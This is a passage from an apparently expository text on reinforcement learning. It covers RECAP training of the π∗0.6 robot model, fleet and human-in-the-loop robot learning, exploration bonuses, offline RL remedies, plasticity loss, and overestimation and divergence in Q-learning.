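Both the standard deviation and the mean are taken over the old policy's actions. At the junction, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the mean is 8.05, so the relative gain is about 0.00004. The label is safe but changes almost nothing. Russo points out that engineers can detect this failure without new rollouts by measuring how far the policy has moved.

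A threshold can speed up learning. Requesting a return above 8.05 improves the average about 18 times as much as requesting success. But with a threshold of 9, only the lucky short trips would qualify, and the average would fall to 8.0. Russo found the same pattern in a simulated choice among 100 options, where 99 had volatile rewards averaging 0.5 and one reliably gave about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds did much better than the safe label, but very high ones shifted the policy toward the volatile options and made it worse.

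Repetition also helps. If the robot collects new trips with each new policy, recalculates the average and trains again, each round multiplies the odds of taking the short corridor by 0.8. The corridor's share falls from 50% to 44%, then to 39%, and drops below 1% after 21 rounds.

### How RECAP trains π∗0.6

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used advantage labels to train π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model that controls two robot arms. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (*π∗0.6*, 2025) call the training method RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". They presented a revised version (2026) at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems.

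The policy generates its actions by flow matching, which makes the exact probability of an action hard to compute. Policy gradient methods need that probability, but supervised training with a label does not.

The researchers first train a value network and a labelled policy on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They then fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, with every action labelled positive, so that it is good enough to practise. After that, they repeat these steps:

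1. The robot attempts the task, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. The researchers add the new attempts to the earlier data for the task and train the value network on all of it. The reward is −1 for each step, with a large extra penalty for failure, so the predicted value is roughly minus the number of steps left until success.
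3. The value network estimates the advantage of each recorded action, and the program turns this into a label, the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label.
4. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. For 30% of examples, training omits the label, so the network also learns how the data look without it.

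The value network has a 670-million-parameter backbone and predicts probabilities over 201 bins. Its target is the full return, without bootstrapping. For the label, the program compares predictions 50 steps apart:

Aₜ = rₜ + … + rₜ₊₄₉ + V(oₜ₊₅₀) − V(oₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at step t. Suppose the network predicts that 500 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 430. The advantage is −50 − 430 + 500 = +20, which means the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the later prediction is 470, the advantage is −20.

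This comparison can identify a mistake before its effects are visible. Physical Intelligence's announcement *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot that struggles to insert the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it gripped the holder at the wrong angle. A good value network's prediction drops at the grip, so the grip gets the negative label even though the difficulty appears only during insertion.

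Using predictions also reduces the effect of luck on the label. Suppose the short corridor had a doorway just before the slippery patch, and the label compared the predicted values at the junction and the doorway. With correct predictions, every short trip would have an advantage of −0.05, whether or not the robot later fell. Chance events within the 50 steps and errors in the value network still affect the label. During the initial training on demonstrations, RECAP instead uses the return of the whole attempt, which takes less computation but is noisier.

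The label is positive only when the advantage exceeds a threshold. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own attempts counted as positive, but for folding T-shirts and shorts they lowered this to 10%, because the policy was already reliable and they wanted it to be faster. With a stricter threshold, only more exceptional actions count as positive, and some of those may only have been lucky. They have not systematically tested how sensitive the results are to this choice.

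Labelling every correction as positive assumes that the expert acted well, which the researchers accept is not always true. They regard corrections as most useful for fixing large mistakes, while the robot's own attempts help it refine details such as speed.

Each round starts again from the originally trained networks because the researchers found that this helped avoid drift. A round averages about 200 GPU-hours. After training, the policy always receives the positive label and does not need the value network. The program can also strengthen the label's influence by comparing the policy's outputs with and without it, but setting this influence high can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

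### What the robot tests found

Amin and colleagues measured whether attempts succeeded within a time limit, and throughput, the number of successes per hour. The table compares the final policies with the same model before it trained on data from its own attempts.

| Task | Time limit | Data collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 attempts in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50% |
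| Fold varied laundry | 500 s | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | 600 attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled after an initial drop |

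The varied-laundry figures are for button-up shirts, one of the hardest of the 11 item types. The system's success rate was about 90% or higher on the other tasks. In separate demonstrations, it made espresso for 13 hours and assembled 59 boxes in a chocolate factory.

In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this result to the robot's own attempts alone. However, the appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 attempts with human corrections for the same test, so it is unclear whether the robot learned to avoid the failure without human help.

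The results in the table show the combined effect of extra practice, corrections and labels. The researchers also used the same robot data for folding T-shirts and shorts to train policies with a version of PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions with higher advantages more strongly. RECAP had by far the highest throughput. However, both alternatives started from a model without the earlier label training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the final training method. PPO also had to learn from a fixed set of older attempts instead of fresh ones.

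The 2026 version adds a test that removes the robot's own attempts from the training data and keeps the demonstrations and corrections. Removing the attempts lowered performance on the same folding task, so the robot's own experience contributed something that the human data did not. In none of the tests was a policy trained on all the same data without the labels, which would have shown most directly how much the labels helped.

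Physical Intelligence developed the method and ran all these tests in the same settings where it had collected the practice data. Two outside groups have tried their own versions of RECAP on different tasks. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compares its method with an open-source reproduction of RECAP, because the official code and trained models were not available. The comparison covers only training on a fixed set of data, and the researchers do not claim that either method is better. In *SOP* (2026), policies trained separately for each task succeeded 75% of the time at restocking a freezer and 86% at restocking an open cooler. A single policy trained on several tasks reached 75% and 80%.

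## Learning from data that the controller itself produces

A controller's predictions determine its actions, its actions determine which outcomes it observes, and those outcomes train its next predictions. A wrong prediction can therefore prevent the controller from collecting the data that would have corrected it. In ordinary supervised learning, the network's predictions do not affect its training examples. A network that mistakes a cat for a dog still receives the correct label, and the photographs it sees next are the same as if it had been right.

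### One early fall

Suppose a cleaner has dried the floor of the short corridor, so the delivery robot now falls on only 5% of its trips there. The short corridor is now worth 9.5, and the long one is still worth 8.1. The robot always picks the action with the highest predicted value. Its learning rate is 0.5, and its predictions start at 9 for the short corridor and 8.1 for the long one.

The robot takes the short corridor and happens to fall. The target is 0, so the prediction for that corridor drops to 4.5. From then on the robot takes the long corridor, which returns exactly the predicted 8.1. The training log shows no errors, but the robot loses 1.4 points on every trip.

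A later fall would have had the same effect. The prediction for the short corridor cannot exceed 10, so with this learning rate any fall brings it to 5 or less. The robot will therefore eventually abandon the better route for good, after 20 trips on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would take about two falls in a row to make the robot abandon the route.

A greedy controller corrects predictions that are too high because it acts on them. If the robot predicted 9.8 for the long corridor, it would go that way, collect 8.1 and lower the prediction. If the prediction is so low that the robot avoids the corridor, it collects no data there to correct it. In a neural network, training on other states can still change that prediction, but the change reflects no new evidence about the corridor.

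### Random actions and entropy bonuses

Exploration means taking actions that currently look worse in order to learn about them. The simplest method is to act at random some of the time. With the ε-greedy rule and ε = 0.1, the robot takes the short corridor on one visit in 20. Two successful trips raise the prediction from 4.5 to 7.25 and then to 8.6, so the robot usually returns to the better route after about 40 visits.

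Random actions rarely form a useful sequence. If a reward requires the right choice between two actions 20 times in a row, random choices will earn it about once in a million attempts. On a physical robot, random movements can also break things.

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that Zhuang and colleagues used in some of their critic experiments, maximises:

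J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ₊₁ + βH(π(·|sₜ)))]

Here H is the entropy of the action probabilities and β sets the size of the bonus. For a single choice, the best policy under this objective is the softmax rule with temperature β. With β = 1 and predictions of 4.5 and 8.1, the robot tries the short corridor about once in 38 visits. With β = 0.1, it practically never does, so a suitable β depends on the scale of the rewards.

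The bonus also still applies after there is nothing left to learn. When β is 1, a robot that has learned that the two corridors are worth 9.5 and 8.1 still takes the worse one on a fifth of its visits. Designers therefore often reduce β during training.

### Optimism and novelty

A controller can instead direct its exploration at actions it has rarely tried. Optimism under uncertainty adds a bonus to each predicted value and picks the action with the highest total:

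Q(s,a) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s,a))

N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s,a) is the number of times the controller took the action there, and c is a constant. As in AlphaZero's search, the bonus shrinks as the controller repeats an action. With c = 2, the robot tries the short corridor again on about its 68th visit to the junction. If that trip succeeds, the robot takes the corridor again on its next visit, because the bonus is still large after only two trips.

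Counting how often each situation has occurred works badly with camera images, which almost never repeat exactly. Engineers can train several networks and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, but the networks may all predict the same wrong value for a situation that was not in their training data. Optimism about unfamiliar actions can also be dangerous, because a robot that has never driven down a staircase would get a large bonus for doing so.

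Novelty bonuses change the reward itself, so a controller can plan a long route to somewhere new. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a version in which seeing observation o earns:

1 / √(N(o) + 1)

N(o) is the number of earlier sightings of the observation o. The reward is 1 for the first sighting, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. For observations that rarely repeat, Bellemare and colleagues (2016) replaced the true count with an estimate based on how much a model's probability for an observation changes after the model is trained on that observation again.

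Novelty bonuses typically fail when the environment contains a source of endless variety, such as a television showing static. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, a controller can either carry out an inspection or keep a random display running. The inspection gives at most two nonzero observations, while the display keeps producing different ones. Over a long enough horizon, running the display yields a larger total bonus, even though the display's degree of randomness is already known and the controller learns nothing from watching it.

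One remedy is to give the controller a bonus when a model's predictions improve. The improvement stops when only noise is left to predict. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested such a method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The method reached useful scores within 20 million steps, while the comparison methods needed more than 40 million. The bonus faded as the controller finished exploring familiar rooms and rose sharply when it entered a new region.

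A bonus can also start afresh with each attempt, which suits environments whose layout changes every time. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes one called E3B:

bₜ = φ(oₜ)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(oₜ)

Here φ(oₜ) is a list of features of the observation, and the matrix C records which features have already appeared in this attempt. The features come from a network trained to predict which action led from one observation to the next, so they mostly reflect things the controller can influence. If each room had its own single feature, the first visit to a room would give a bonus of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. The features depend only on the current observation, so a second corridor that looks like the first gives little bonus, even if the robot has never been there.

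### Learning from a fixed record

When exploration is too slow or dangerous but engineers have a large record of past behaviour, they can use offline reinforcement learning, which trains a controller on that record alone. The controller is meant to outperform the recorded behaviour, so training has to evaluate actions that the record may not contain.

Suppose the record covers equal numbers of trips through the two original corridors, worth 8.0 and 8.1, and none down the staircase. The network has learned that shorter routes are often better and predicts 9 for the staircase, whose true value is 0. A robot that was still collecting data would drive down the staircase once and lower the prediction. In offline training the prediction stays at 9. The Q-learning target for the step from the storeroom to the junction then becomes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 instead of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so the error spreads to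 states that the record covers well.

The first remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. For an actor μ that outputs one action, training maximises:

Q(s,μ(s)) − β‖μ(s) − a‖²

Here a is the recorded action. ReBRAC applies a similar penalty in the critic's targets, so that actions far from the record also contribute less to earlier predictions. The penalty limits how much the controller can improve on a poor record. Penalizing squared distance can also favor a bad action. If half the recorded drivers passed a pillar on the left and half on the right, the action closest to both leads into the pillar.

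Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the actions free and lowers the values of unrecorded ones. It adds a term to the critic's loss:

β[log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_data)]

Minimising the term pushes high predictions down and pushes the prediction for the recorded action a_data up. If the predictions are 9 for the staircase and 8.1 and 8.0 for the two corridors, the staircase's prediction is pushed down with a strength of 0.56, and the corridors' predictions are pushed up with strengths of 0.27 and 0.29. TD errors counteract the push for the corridors, because the record contains their outcomes. The staircase has no recorded outcomes, so its prediction keeps falling until it is below the others. The false peak survives if β is too small, while a β that is too large makes the controller do little more than imitate the recorded actions.

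Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the method behind the critics in Guided Action Flow, keeps unrecorded actions out of its targets by taking later values from its second network, V. With the same error weights as in Guided Action Flow, V at the junction settles at 8.07, between the average of the two corridors and the better one. The storeroom's target is 0.9 × 8.07 = 7.26, close to the correct 7.29, and the staircase has no effect on it. But the critic may still predict 9 for the staircase, and a program that later searches freely for the highest score would find it.

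None of these methods can distinguish good untried actions from bad ones. Doing so requires new data, such as the extra grasps that improved QT-Opt's controller after its offline training.

### How the offline methods compare in 2026

The remedies perform differently depending on how the policy uses the critic. Dong, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, trained flow policies to follow the critic's gradient at the actions they generate. Their method, SQAM, adds a penalty similar to CQL's, but only at the action the policy has just produced:

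c[Q(s,a_policy) − Q(s,a_data)]

This remedy worked best on two difficult groups of block-moving tasks. An IQL-style critic and ReBRAC's penalty on targets performed about as well as no remedy, probably because the policy followed the critic's gradient at its own actions, where an IQL critic is not trained and a distance penalty does not correct the predicted value.

SQAM succeeded 75% of the time across 50 simulated tasks from the OGBench benchmark, compared with 68% for the best earlier method. On tasks with four blocks, the success rates were 54% and 19%, but on tasks with two blocks SQAM did worse, at 58% against 81%. IFQL, which combines IQL with a flow policy, averaged only 35% but reached 93% in a medium-sized maze for a simulated humanoid, one point below SQAM.

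Staying close to the data also remains competitive. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) updates the older method's network design, optimisation and regularisation, and reports an average score of 74.8 over ten OGBench categories. The two methods' averages are similar, but they come from separate experiments and so cannot be used to rank the methods. The similarity also makes it hard to credit a high score to a particular remedy, since other changes to the training recipe can matter just as much.

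Altering a finished policy can make it worse, even when a pessimistic critic guides the change. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) moved a frozen policy's actions one step in the direction that a CQL or IQL critic scored higher. The CQL step improved on the frozen policy in 4 of 12 combinations of task and goal, and the IQL step in 5. On one dataset for a hopping robot, the IQL step made the controller fail for every goal. The test used only one step size, so a smaller step might have done better.

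### Changes in the network during long training

A controller that collects its own data trains on a growing record. If it samples from the whole record at every step, it uses early transitions more often than later ones. By step 10,000, it has sampled a transition from step 100 nearly seven times as often as one from step 5,000. The network may overfit to the early transitions, act on what it learned from them and collect more data like them.

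Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this tendency the primacy bias. In their central experiment, as described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, they trained a SAC controller excessively on its first 100 steps of experience. Its performance suffered for hundreds of thousands of steps afterwards, even though it kept collecting new data.

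One remedy is to reset part of the network to random weights at regular intervals. The replay buffer keeps the controller's past experience, so the new weights can relearn from a record that now contains much more than the early data. Resets consistently improved performance on Atari games and simulated control tasks.

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. Lyle and colleagues (2022) measured it by asking networks at different stages of training to fit new random labels. Networks from later in training did worse, although the labels were no harder. Dohare and colleagues (2024) found that standard networks could lose all their plasticity within a few million updates when the task kept changing.

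The survey lists several changes that can cause this:

- Many units output zero whenever their input is negative. If training pushes a unit's input below zero for every observation, its gradient is also zero and the unit never recovers.
- The weights grow, so an update of the same size changes the network's behaviour less.
- Different units come to compute nearly the same feature, which leaves the network fewer distinct features to build on.

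These changes do not always occur together, which may explain why no single remedy works everywhere. Engineers can reset whole layers, or use continual backpropagation, which replaces a few little-used units at a time. They can also add layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network at a steady scale. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes a lighter intervention that adjusts how much each training sample counts, to counter shrinking gradients.

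Combining remedies for plasticity loss can work less well than using one alone. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC controllers on three simulated tasks with different amounts of noise in the observations and actions. The remedies helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as observation noise increased. But resets combined with layer normalisation did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise.

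Noise sped up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks and sometimes protected the network in easier ones. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable TD learning caused more damage than the gradual loss of plasticity, so a remedy for plasticity loss would not address the main problem there. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the amount of random variation in a PPO policy's actions significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses. This variation therefore affects both what data the controller collects and how well it can learn from them.

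### Repeated rounds on physical robots

Many robotics groups keep the policy fixed while the robot collects a batch of attempts, then retrain it and repeat. As the policy improves, fewer of its attempts contain the failures it still needs to learn from. Ankile and colleagues describe a policy that succeeded 86% of the time, with 95% of its failures coming from a quarter of the starting positions. Practice spread evenly across all starting positions would mostly repeat what the robot could already do.

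In each round, the Mulligan method starts some attempts exactly where the last policy failed and the rest as far as possible from any position already tried. An operator places the objects, watches every attempt and takes over when necessary. If the robot drops something, the correction shows only how to pick it up again, so the operator may also restart from the same position and demonstrate the whole task without the mistake. With the same number of supervised attempts, Mulligan produced better policies than starting from evenly spread positions did.

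Continuous learning had trouble with varied starting positions. In a simulated task of placing a square nut, a standard method succeeded 84% of the time with a narrow range of starting positions and 0% with a broad one. With human interventions during training, the success rates were 94% and 2%.

In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to get more from each hour of human work. Two people supervised twelve robots. One stayed at a virtual-reality station and took control of robots in difficulty. The other walked the floor, decided when a robot needed help and reset the scenes, often to arrangements where the policy tended to fail. A vision-language model then split the robots' unaided attempts into segments, kept those that made progress or recovered from a mistake, and discarded idle stretches and the mistakes themselves.

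| Task | Success at start, after round 1, after round 2 | Successes per hour | Human recoveries used per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20%, 45%, 80% | 10, 19, 42 | 201, 242 |
| Load a microplate reader | 30%, 45%, 90% | 13, 18, 42 | 168, 134 |
| Move four test tubes | 35%, 55%, 95% | 14, 20, 37 | 352, 300 |
| Prepare a magnetic stirrer | 55%, 90% | 66, 112 | 230 |

In the three tasks with two rounds, the first round made the robots succeed more often but work more slowly. The time to move the test tubes, for example, rose from 93 to 105 seconds. Zhai and colleagues explain that the policy had learned to recover from mistakes but still made them. In the second round, the policy produced more clean successes to train on, and the time fell back to 93 seconds.

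In each round, the researchers also trained a policy from the same starting point on the human recoveries but not the robots' own segments. Adding those segments made the gain in success 1.5 to 3 times as large. So the robots' own data helped, but the comparison does not isolate the benefit of cutting out mistakes, because it included no policy trained on the uncut attempts. The success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 test attempts per policy, so individual figures are uncertain.

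### Learning across 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested whether robots could continue to improve without new human actions to imitate. Its two-armed robots shared a policy that experts had already trained with demonstrations and corrections. After that, they improved it in a continuous loop:

1. Each robot attempts the task with a recent version of the policy, and an operator marks the attempt as a success or failure.
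2. Successful attempts go into a shared buffer. The policy never imitates a failed attempt.
3. For each failure, the program takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end. It searches the successful attempts for the ten most similar passages.
4. Training imitates the successful attempts but draws these passages more often, together with a second of movement before and after each one.
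5. The robots receive the updated policy.

A failure on one robot can direct training towards another robot's success in a similar situation. The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. With the largest fleets, average success over five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. With the smallest fleets, the success rate ended lower than it started on every task.

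| Task | Start | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16) |
| Fold a T-shirt | 85.8% | 83.3% (4) | 98.3% (16) |
| Plug in a charger and put away a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% (2) | 97.5% (16) |
| Assemble a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8) | 93.3% (32) |
| Pack a phone box | 79.2% | 50.8% (4) | 98.3% (96) |

A few robots may not produce enough varied successes to match the failures, and the policy may also learn the quirks of individual machines. In the earlier stage with expert corrections, training on a single robot had reduced success at stool assembly on other robots from 63.3% to 1.7%. Each robot practised for the same time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets also produced more data, and the experiment cannot separate the benefit of more robots from that of more attempts.

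With 16 robots packing phone boxes, the full method reached 86.7%. Imitation alone, drawing evenly from all successful attempts, reached 64.2%, well below the starting policy. Sending out a new policy every 500 training steps worked better than every 100 or every 1,500.

The fleet method also beat the researchers' own version of RECAP by an average of 11.5 percentage points, but that version had only one round of training and far less new data. For the phone box, it used 458 new attempts, whereas the 96 robots made 9,834 in one day.

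Each of those 9,834 attempts needed an outcome label, and operators also had to reset the scenes and watch for safety. Before this stage, experts had supplied demonstrations and 978 partly corrected attempts at the same task. People controlled the robot 58% of the time in those corrected attempts. The software kept the fleet running through 30 faults, which took up 1.3% of the robots' working time, but all 96 robots stopped for an hour during the operators' lunch break.

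## Value predictions that are wrong about the reward

A value network can predict the wrong return even when the reward measures exactly what the designers want. Some errors come from too little data and shrink as the controller collects more. Others come from how training computes its targets, and further training can make them larger.

### Why the highest prediction tends to be too high

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction with two corridors, each worth 8. The network's prediction for each corridor has an independent, normally distributed error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each prediction is therefore correct on average. The higher of the two predictions, x and y, is:

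max(x,y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2

The first term averages 8. The difference x − y has a standard deviation of √2, so its average size is √2 × √(2/π) = 1.13, and half of that is 0.56. The higher prediction therefore averages 8.56. With ten corridors, the highest prediction averages 9.54, because there are more chances for a large positive error.

Researchers call this maximisation bias. It does not depend on the errors being normal. The highest prediction is never lower than the prediction for any particular action, so its average cannot be lower either:

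E[maxₐ Q̂(s,a)] ≥ maxₐ E[Q̂(s,a)]

The bias almost disappears when one action is clearly the best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calculates the bias for an owner deciding whether to keep or replace a high-mileage engine, where the better choice is worth 0.231 more. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 raise the higher prediction by only 0.00001 on average, but errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 raise it by 0.18, more than three quarters of the real difference.

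The errors can arise even without randomness. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) fitted a separate curve to the values of each of ten equally good actions, using exact values at a few states and leaving out different states for each action. At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves was above the true value. A more flexible type of curve passed through every given value but had larger errors in between, which made the overestimation worse. A large neural network trained on limited data is also a flexible function fitted to few values.

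### How the excess reaches earlier states

The Q-learning target includes the highest prediction for the next state, so the excess in that prediction carries over to the state before it. If the junction with ten corridors is one step from the storeroom and γ is 0.9, the storeroom's target averages 0.9 × 9.54 = 8.59 instead of 7.2. If the storeroom also has ten equally good exits, and their predictions vary around that target with errors of the same size, the highest prediction averages 10.12. In a long chain of such states, the excess approaches 1.54/(1 − 0.9) = 15.4.

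An equal excess in every state would not change the robot's choices, but the excess depends on how many actions a state has and how uncertain their values are. Suppose the robot can enter a hall with ten doors, each worth 8, or a passage with a single exit worth 9. The passage is better by 0.9 points after discounting. If the network predicts the passage's value correctly but the doors' values with errors of 1, the average targets are 8.59 for the hall and 8.1 for the passage, so training favours the hall.

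Going to the hall corrects this only slowly. Each visit lowers the prediction for the door the robot takes, but the maximum then comes from another door whose prediction is still too high. If the predictions were stored in a table, enough visits to every door would remove the errors, but in a network, updates to the shared weights keep creating new ones.

### Atari measurements and double Q-learning

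Before 2015, researchers did not know whether this bias mattered in large networks. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN on 49 Atari games by comparing its average predicted value with the discounted returns its best policy then obtained. The predictions were too high in every game. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, they grew enormously, and scores fell at the same time. In *Pong*, DQN overestimated slightly and still played almost perfectly.

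The remedy is double Q-learning, which van Hasselt had introduced for tables in 2010. It trains two value predictors on different data. One picks the best next action and the other supplies its value:

target = r + γQ₂(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q₁(s′,a′))

A large positive error in Q₁ can still determine which action the target uses, but it no longer adds to the target. If the two predictors' errors are independent, the error in Q₂ for the chosen action averages 0. For the junction with ten equal corridors, the result averages 8 instead of 9.54.

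When the actions differ in value, double Q-learning's estimates are slightly too low, because Q₁ sometimes picks the worse action. For corridors worth 8.1 and 8.0 and errors of 1, the correct value is 8.1. Double Q-learning's estimate averages 8.05, compared with 8.62 for ordinary Q-learning.

DQN already had a second network, the target network. Double DQN uses the current network to choose the action and the target network to evaluate it, and otherwise leaves DQN unchanged. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, this change raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%. The score rose from 233% to 617% in *Road Runner* but fell from 63% to 21% in *Centipede*.

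The target network is an older copy of the current network, so the two tend to make the same mistakes. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games, all except *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their method trains two value outputs, each of which evaluates the actions that the other selects. The outputs share the network's hidden layers but train on different batches of data. This reduced overestimation in 42 games, improved learning in 47, and raised the typical score by 31%.

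Separating the two predictors more fully lowered their predictions but did not improve the scores. With two entirely separate networks, the predictions were often too low, and the gain over Double DQN was 23%. Giving each network its own replay buffer lowered the predictions again and made performance much worse. Making the predictors more independent reduces bias, but each network then learns from less data and cannot use features the other has learned.

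### The lower of two critics

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) reports that the Double DQN remedy did not prevent overestimation in actor-critic methods. It proposes clipped double Q-learning, which trains two critics and uses the lower prediction for the action a′ that the policy picks:

target = r + γ min[Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′)]

Soft actor-critic and many other methods for robot control use this rule. Both critics train on the same target and the same data, so their errors are not fully independent, and taking the minimum does not remove an error they share.

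When the two critics' errors are independent, the minimum of their predictions tends to be too low. Suppose an action is worth 8 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The minimum averages 7.44 if the policy's choice of action is unrelated to the errors, and 7.72 if the policy picks whichever of two equally good actions the first critic scores higher. Bootstrapping passes this underestimate back to earlier states, just as it does an overestimate.

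The shortfall grows with uncertainty, so the rule favours actions whose values are more certain. Suppose one action is worth 8.5 and the critics' errors for it have a standard deviation of 2, while another is worth 8 and has errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lower of the two critics' predictions averages 7.37 for the first action and 7.72 for the second, so the worse action looks better. If the controller then avoids the first action, it collects no data that would make that action's value more certain. Ciosek and colleagues (2019) described this excessive pessimism and proposed making the controller optimistic when it explores.

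### Self-reinforcing values after a reward

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, argue that deep Q-learning has another source of overestimation, which starts with a reward. A typical Q-network computes one set of features from the screen and has a separate output for each action. Consecutive screens look almost the same, so raising the prediction for an action in one state also raises it for that action in the next. The loop then works as follows:

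1. The controller takes action a in state s and receives a positive reward.
2. Training raises Q(s,a), and the shared features also raise Q(s′,a) in the next state.
3. Action a now has the highest prediction in s′, so the target becomes r + γQ(s′,a).
4. This higher target raises Q(s,a) again.

Suppose the reward is 1, no further reward follows and γ is 0.9, so the true value is 1. If Q(s′,a) always equals Q(s,a), successive targets are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching r/(1 − γ) = 10. With γ = 0.99, the usual value for Atari, the limit is 100. In real training, the estimate would normally stay below this limit because updates from other transitions out of s′ lower Q(s′,a).

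As evidence, Chen and colleagues counted how often the next action with the highest predicted value was the same as the action just taken in the game *Alien*. The two matched far more often than chance would predict, which is about twice in each batch of 32 transitions. However, continuing in the same direction is often the right move in a maze game, which weakens this evidence. The count also includes transitions without a reward.

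To test this more directly, the researchers broke the loop by barring the target from using the same action again after a positive reward. This clearly improved scores in *Alien* but made little difference in *Amidar*, *Bank Heist* and *Breakout*, where the version without the rule was sometimes slightly better. They suggest that the loop does most harm when rewards are frequent, and may help by strengthening the signal when rewards are rare. The rule also forces the target to use a worse action when repeating the same one is best.

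### When bootstrapped values diverge

Maximisation bias makes values too high, but under some conditions values can grow without limit even when training takes no maximum. Three ingredients have to occur together, and researchers call the combination the deadly triad:

- function approximation, which means that one set of weights produces the predictions for many states
- bootstrapping
- off-policy data

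Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate it with an example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. A controller moves from one state to a second, and every reward is 0. The value predictor has a single weight w. It predicts w for the first state and 2w for the second, so it is correct only when w = 0. If training updates only the first state, the change in w is:

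Δw = α(0 + γ × 2w − w) = α(2γ − 1)w

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. The update moves the first prediction toward its target of 1.8w, but this also raises the second prediction, which moves the target further away. Starting from w = 1, the weight reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates. The weight grows whenever γ is above one half.

In this example, removing any one ingredient stops w from growing. If the predictions were stored in a table, the second state's prediction would not change, and the first would settle at 0.9 times that number. With full returns, the target would be 0 and w would shrink by 10% on every update. With on-policy data, training would also update the second state, where the controller spends several steps for each visit to the first. Each of those updates would lower w by at least 4%, and together they would more than cancel the growth.

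A target network only slows the problem down. If training fully matches the frozen target before each copy, w grows by a factor of 1.8 per copy.

DQN combines all three ingredients and still learned to play many games. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of it in 336 configurations on each of 57 Atari games, three times each. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, no true value can be larger than 100, so any larger prediction was wrong. The researchers called such predictions soft divergence.

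It happened in 61% of the runs that used Q-learning without a target network. The rate fell to 33% when a different network chose the action but the network in training still evaluated it. Methods that took the value from a target network were the most stable. Overestimation and a rapidly moving target therefore both contribute to the problem.

The predictions often rose above a million and then returned to plausible levels, but they did not grow without limit in any run. Adding a second trainable weight to the two-state example has the same effect, as the predictions first grow and then settle at 0. However, larger networks showed soft divergence more often than smaller ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The runs were also fairly short, at about 20 million frames each.

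### Small training errors and large value errors

Divergence is easy to spot because the predictions become absurd. Values can also be badly wrong while the training error is close to zero. Let Δ be the predicted value minus the true value. The true values satisfy the recursive form of the return exactly, so subtracting it from the predictions gives:

average TD error at (s,a) = −Δ(s,a) + γE[Δ(s′,a′)]

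Training thus measures the difference between errors at successive steps, not the errors themselves. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every prediction in an endless task is 10 too high. The TD errors are only 0.1 in size. If another network's predictions alternate between 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low, its TD errors are about 0.2 in size. The second network is 100 times more accurate, but its TD errors are about twice as large.

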